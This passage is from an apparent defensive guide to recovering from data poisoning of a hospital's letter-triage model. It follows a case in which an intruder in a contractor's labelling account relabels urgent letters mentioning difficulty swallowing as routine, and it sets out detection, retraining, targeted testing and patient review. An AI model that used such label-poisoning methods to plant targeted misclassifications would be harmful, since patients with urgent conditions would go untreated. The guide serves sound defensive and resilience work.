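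CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before release. It also advises checking the signature just before loading the model. At the hospital group, the training system signs first and the clinical safety officer signs after testing. The server loads a model only if it has both signatures. This follows the advice in *Development-time threats*, published by the software security foundation OWASP, to have different people create, review and deploy changes to a model's behaviour.

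CoSAI describes three levels of signing. The first shows that nobody has changed a model since its creator signed it. The second also links the model to the models it was built from, and the third adds details such as test results that software can check against an organisation's rules. The hospital group needs the second level because its model is built from someone else's. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but many publishers don't sign theirs. If the base model has no signature, the group can sign its own copy on the day it downloads it, though this shows only that the copy hasn't changed since then.

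### A separate test and a manual fallback

The clinical safety officer keeps the test set where the training team can't read it. The team submits a model and receives only its scores. The set includes 600 urgent letters. A normal version of the model misses about 18 of them (3%), meaning it puts them in a less urgent category. The officer rejects any version that misses 30 or more. This rule has a less than 1% chance of rejecting a normal version and about a 98% chance of rejecting one that misses 7% of urgent letters.

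If there is no trustworthy model, nurses sort the letters by hand. At two minutes a letter, 1,000 letters take 33 hours, or nearly seven hours each for five nurses. The plan lists who they are, who covers their usual work and where they find the letters if the system is down.

### Recovery time and recovery point

A recovery time objective limits how long a service may be unavailable, and a recovery point objective limits how old the restored data may be. TechTarget's *How to establish a recovery time objective RTO* explains that the first concerns a system's availability and the second whether its data are still usable.

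| What the group restores | Recovery time objective | Recovery point objective |
|---|---|---|
| Letter sorting by hand | 2 hours | No letters lost |
| Letter sorting by an earlier model | 24 hours | Model no more than 90 days old |
| Labels after a crash or script error | 24 hours | At most 1 day lost, about 290 labels |
| Labels after poisoning | 5 days | Only suspect labels lost |
| A repaired model | 10 days | Trained on all labels the group still trusts |
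| Guideline store | 24 hours | At most 1 day of updates lost |

The labels need two recovery points because, after poisoning, the latest clean snapshot may be weeks old. In that case, the group has to restore that snapshot and add back the newer labels from accounts it trusts.

The US health department, HHS, has proposed requiring healthcare organisations to have written procedures for restoring certain systems and data within 72 hours. The proposal is a useful comparison but not yet law, and McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that a decision is at least months away. A hospital could restore a model well within 72 hours that is still poisoned, so the group counts a model as restored only once it has passed its tests.

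### Day 60: an intruder in the contractor's account

On the morning of day 60, the contractor tells the group that someone stole the password to its labelling account and has been using it since day 20. In those 40 days, the account supplied about 1,700 labels.

| | With 30 days of backups | With 90 days of backups |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest useful label snapshot | Day 30, with about 470 suspect labels | Day 19, with none |
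| Oldest useful model version | Day 35, trained on suspect labels | Day 14, trained before the theft |
| Clean restore point | None | Day 19 for labels, day 14 for the model |

The response has nine steps. The patient review and the notifications finish last, but both start on day 60.

| Step | Condition for passing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contain | Nobody can use the account, automatic training is off and nurses are sorting the letters | Incident lead |
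| 2. Preserve evidence | The copies match the originals and are in IT security's custody | Head of IT security |
| 3. Trace affected models | Two independent records support the start date, and the team has checked every model in use | Head of machine learning |
| 4. Choose a repair | It removes every suspect label and fits the 10-day limit | Clinical safety officer |
| 5. Rebuild | Every label comes from the clean snapshot or a trusted account | Head of data |
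| 6. Test | The new model passes both tests, and the poisoned one fails the targeted test | Clinical safety officer |
| 7. Return to service | The new model misses no more than six urgent letters in a three-day trial | Medical director |
| 8. Review past decisions | Doctors have read every letter on the review list and arranged any earlier appointments | Medical director |
| 9. Notify | Everyone entitled to a notice has received one | Data protection officer |

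### Containment and evidence

The incident lead disables the account, ends its open sessions and cancels the training run due on day 63. She switches to manual sorting without waiting for proof that the model is faulty. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues note that responders sometimes leave an intruder active to learn more, but warn that the delay can be dangerous. The group has no good reason to take that risk while patients are waiting.

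The Coalition for Secure AI advises copying evidence before containment, which is right for any action that destroys evidence, such as deleting labels or replacing a model. Disabling an account destroys very little, so the incident lead does that first. IT security then copies the label database, the sign-in logs and the suspect models, and records their hashes. It also extends the lock on the day-19 snapshot, because the lock would otherwise expire on day 109, possibly before the investigation ends.

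### Affected models and the start date

The contractor chose day 20 because someone first signed in from an unfamiliar address that day. According to the group's own logs, night-time activity on the account also began on day 20. If the two dates differed, the group would use the earlier one and choose an older restore point.

The team also searches for the same address in the logs of other accounts and systems. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue unnoticed elsewhere. Here the intruder reached only the labelling tool, so the team doesn't need to rebuild its servers.

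The provenance record lists six affected versions, from days 21, 28, 35, 42, 49 and 56. The first trained on about 43 suspect labels and the last on about 1,540. The remaining suspect labels, about 170, arrived too late for any training run. Even the day-21 version is unsafe to keep, because Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a similarly small number of examples.

The search also finds a seventh model, which a dermatology team had fine-tuned from the day-35 model using none of the contractor's labels. A search of the team's dataset alone would have missed it, but this search finds it through the signed link to its parent model.

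### Repair, rebuilding and testing

A training run takes six hours, so retraining is a better choice than unlearning. Each weekly run starts from the base model rather than the previous week's version, so nothing from the six poisoned models will carry over to the new one.

Meanwhile, four doctors reread the 1,700 suspect letters without seeing the intruder's labels. This takes 57 hours in total, or about two working days each. Suppose they find 80 urgent letters that the intruder had marked as routine, all mentioning difficulty swallowing, a possible sign of cancer. An intruder with a labelling account can't write letters, but the tool let users search for them by phrase. Some of the 80 were older letters whose correct labels the intruder had replaced.

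Because the group keeps 90 days of snapshots, the head of data checks the hash of the day-19 snapshot, restores it and adds about 9,700 later labels from other accounts. With only 30 days of snapshots, the group could still delete every label from the stolen account, but it couldn't recover the correct labels that the intruder replaced before day 30. The group doesn't rebuild the guideline store, because the intruder had no access to it and its files still match their hashes.

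The group also has to fix the labelling tool, or another stolen password could lead to the same attack. The tool now assigns letters at random, and each of the contractor's workers has a separate account that requires a second proof of identity.

The usual checks had understandably missed the attack. The 80 malicious labels raised the account's error rate from 3% to about 8%, an increase the second readers were unlikely to notice. In the test set, 12 of the 600 urgent letters mention difficulty swallowing. If the poisoned model missed seven more of those than usual, its total misses would rise from 18 to 25, still below the limit of 30.

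The clinical safety officer therefore adds a targeted test of 100 older urgent letters that mention the symptom and were never in the training data. The group will accept at most ten misses. The day-56 model misses 60 and the new model misses four. The poisoned model has to fail the test, because otherwise the new model's pass would be no evidence that the repair had worked.

### Return to service

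The day-14 model can return to service much sooner than the repaired one because it was trained before the theft and has already handled the hospitals' normal workload. The team puts it back into service on day 61, after confirming the start date and testing the model again. The dermatology team sorts its letters by hand until it has trained a new version from a clean parent.

From day 66 to day 68, the repaired model sorts one hospital's letters in a trial, while nurses sort the same letters without seeing its answers. The trial covers about 1,000 letters, 80 of them urgent. A normal model would miss two or three of the urgent letters, with about a 1% chance of missing more than six. The repaired model passes and replaces the day-14 version on day 69, within the 10-day limit.

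With only 30 days of backups, the group would have had no day-14 model to use in the meantime. Nurses would have had to sort letters by hand for eight more days, about 270 hours of work.

### Patients and notifications

The six poisoned versions sorted about 39,000 letters. On day 60, the group starts running the day-14 model on all of these letters, which takes about 11 hours at one second a letter. Doctors then read every letter that this model rates as more urgent than the poisoned versions did, and every letter that mentions difficulty swallowing. They start with patients who still have no appointment.

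The doctors also read a random sample of 1,000 of the other letters that the poisoned versions had marked as less than urgent. Even a normal model would have missed about 94 urgent letters in this period, so the sample should contain at most two or three missed urgent letters. If it contained ten, the intruder might have had a second target, and the doctors would have to read many more letters. Any patient with a missed urgent letter needs an earlier appointment, whether the intruder or an ordinary error caused the miss.

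The intruder also read patients' letters, so this is a privacy breach as well as a poisoning attack. On day 60, the data protection officer asks the group's lawyers which authorities and patients to notify, and by when. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that every US state has its own rules on breach notification. Stanford Law School's *AI Data Stewardship Framework* describes three levels of severity for data incidents. This incident would be at the highest level, which covers incidents that involve regulators or the police, affect several parties and threaten normal operations.

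The framework also expects suppliers to meet or exceed the organisation's own standards. The group's contract should therefore require the contractor to monitor its accounts and report a stolen password within 24 hours of discovering it. Monitoring is needed because the theft took 40 days to discover, and a reporting deadline alone would not have shortened that.

The incident lead closes the incident after all nine steps have passed and the new model has produced normal results for two weeks. She then writes a report on what happened, what the group did and what it will change.

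### A rehearsal in one day

A team of four can practise most of this on a copy of the system. Beforehand, an organiser from outside the team changes 200 labels in the copied data under one account, starting on a date that only the organiser knows. The organiser then trains two small models, one before that date and one after it, and enters both in the copied provenance record.

| Time | Task | Condition for passing |
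|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The organiser phones to report a stolen account | The team disables it and stops training within 30 minutes |
| 09:30 | Sort 50 letters by hand | The team takes no more than two minutes a letter |
| 11:30 | Find the start date and the affected model | Both match the organiser's notes |
| 12:30 | Restore a clean snapshot | Its hash matches the recorded one |
| 13:30 | Remove the bad labels and train on 5,000 letters | None of the 200 changed labels remains |
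| 15:30 | Test the poisoned and repaired models | The first fails and the second passes |
| 16:30 | Review the day | Every problem has an owner and a deadline |

The organiser should also make one person unavailable during the rehearsal, preferably whoever usually restores the backups. This will show whether anyone else has the password and knows the procedure.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, with practical drills held separately. The hospital group could hold this rehearsal twice a year and spend an hour discussing a different scenario in each of the other two quarters. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues suggest involving suppliers, so the contractor should take part at least once a year.

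### What a low-risk project can leave out

If the same hospital group trained a small model to sort comments about canteen food, that model would score 1 for harm. A mistake would waste a few minutes of someone's time, and the group could switch the model off without affecting any patients.

This project can do without second readers, a separate keeper for the test set, two signatures, a three-day trial and a review of past decisions. Monthly snapshots can replace the nightly ones, as long as the group keeps each one for longer than it might take to notice a problem. The group doesn't need to set a recovery time if staff can read the comments themselves.

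It should still keep a dated copy of the data that nobody can overwrite, a note of which data each model trained on, and a short test to run before each release. It should check the signature or hash of any model it downloads, which takes one command. Someone also needs the authority to switch the model off. A small team could set all this up in a day or two.

The group should reconsider these choices whenever the model gets a new use. If managers began using the canteen model to sort complaints about patient care, the project would no longer be low-risk, even though its files and training data were the same.
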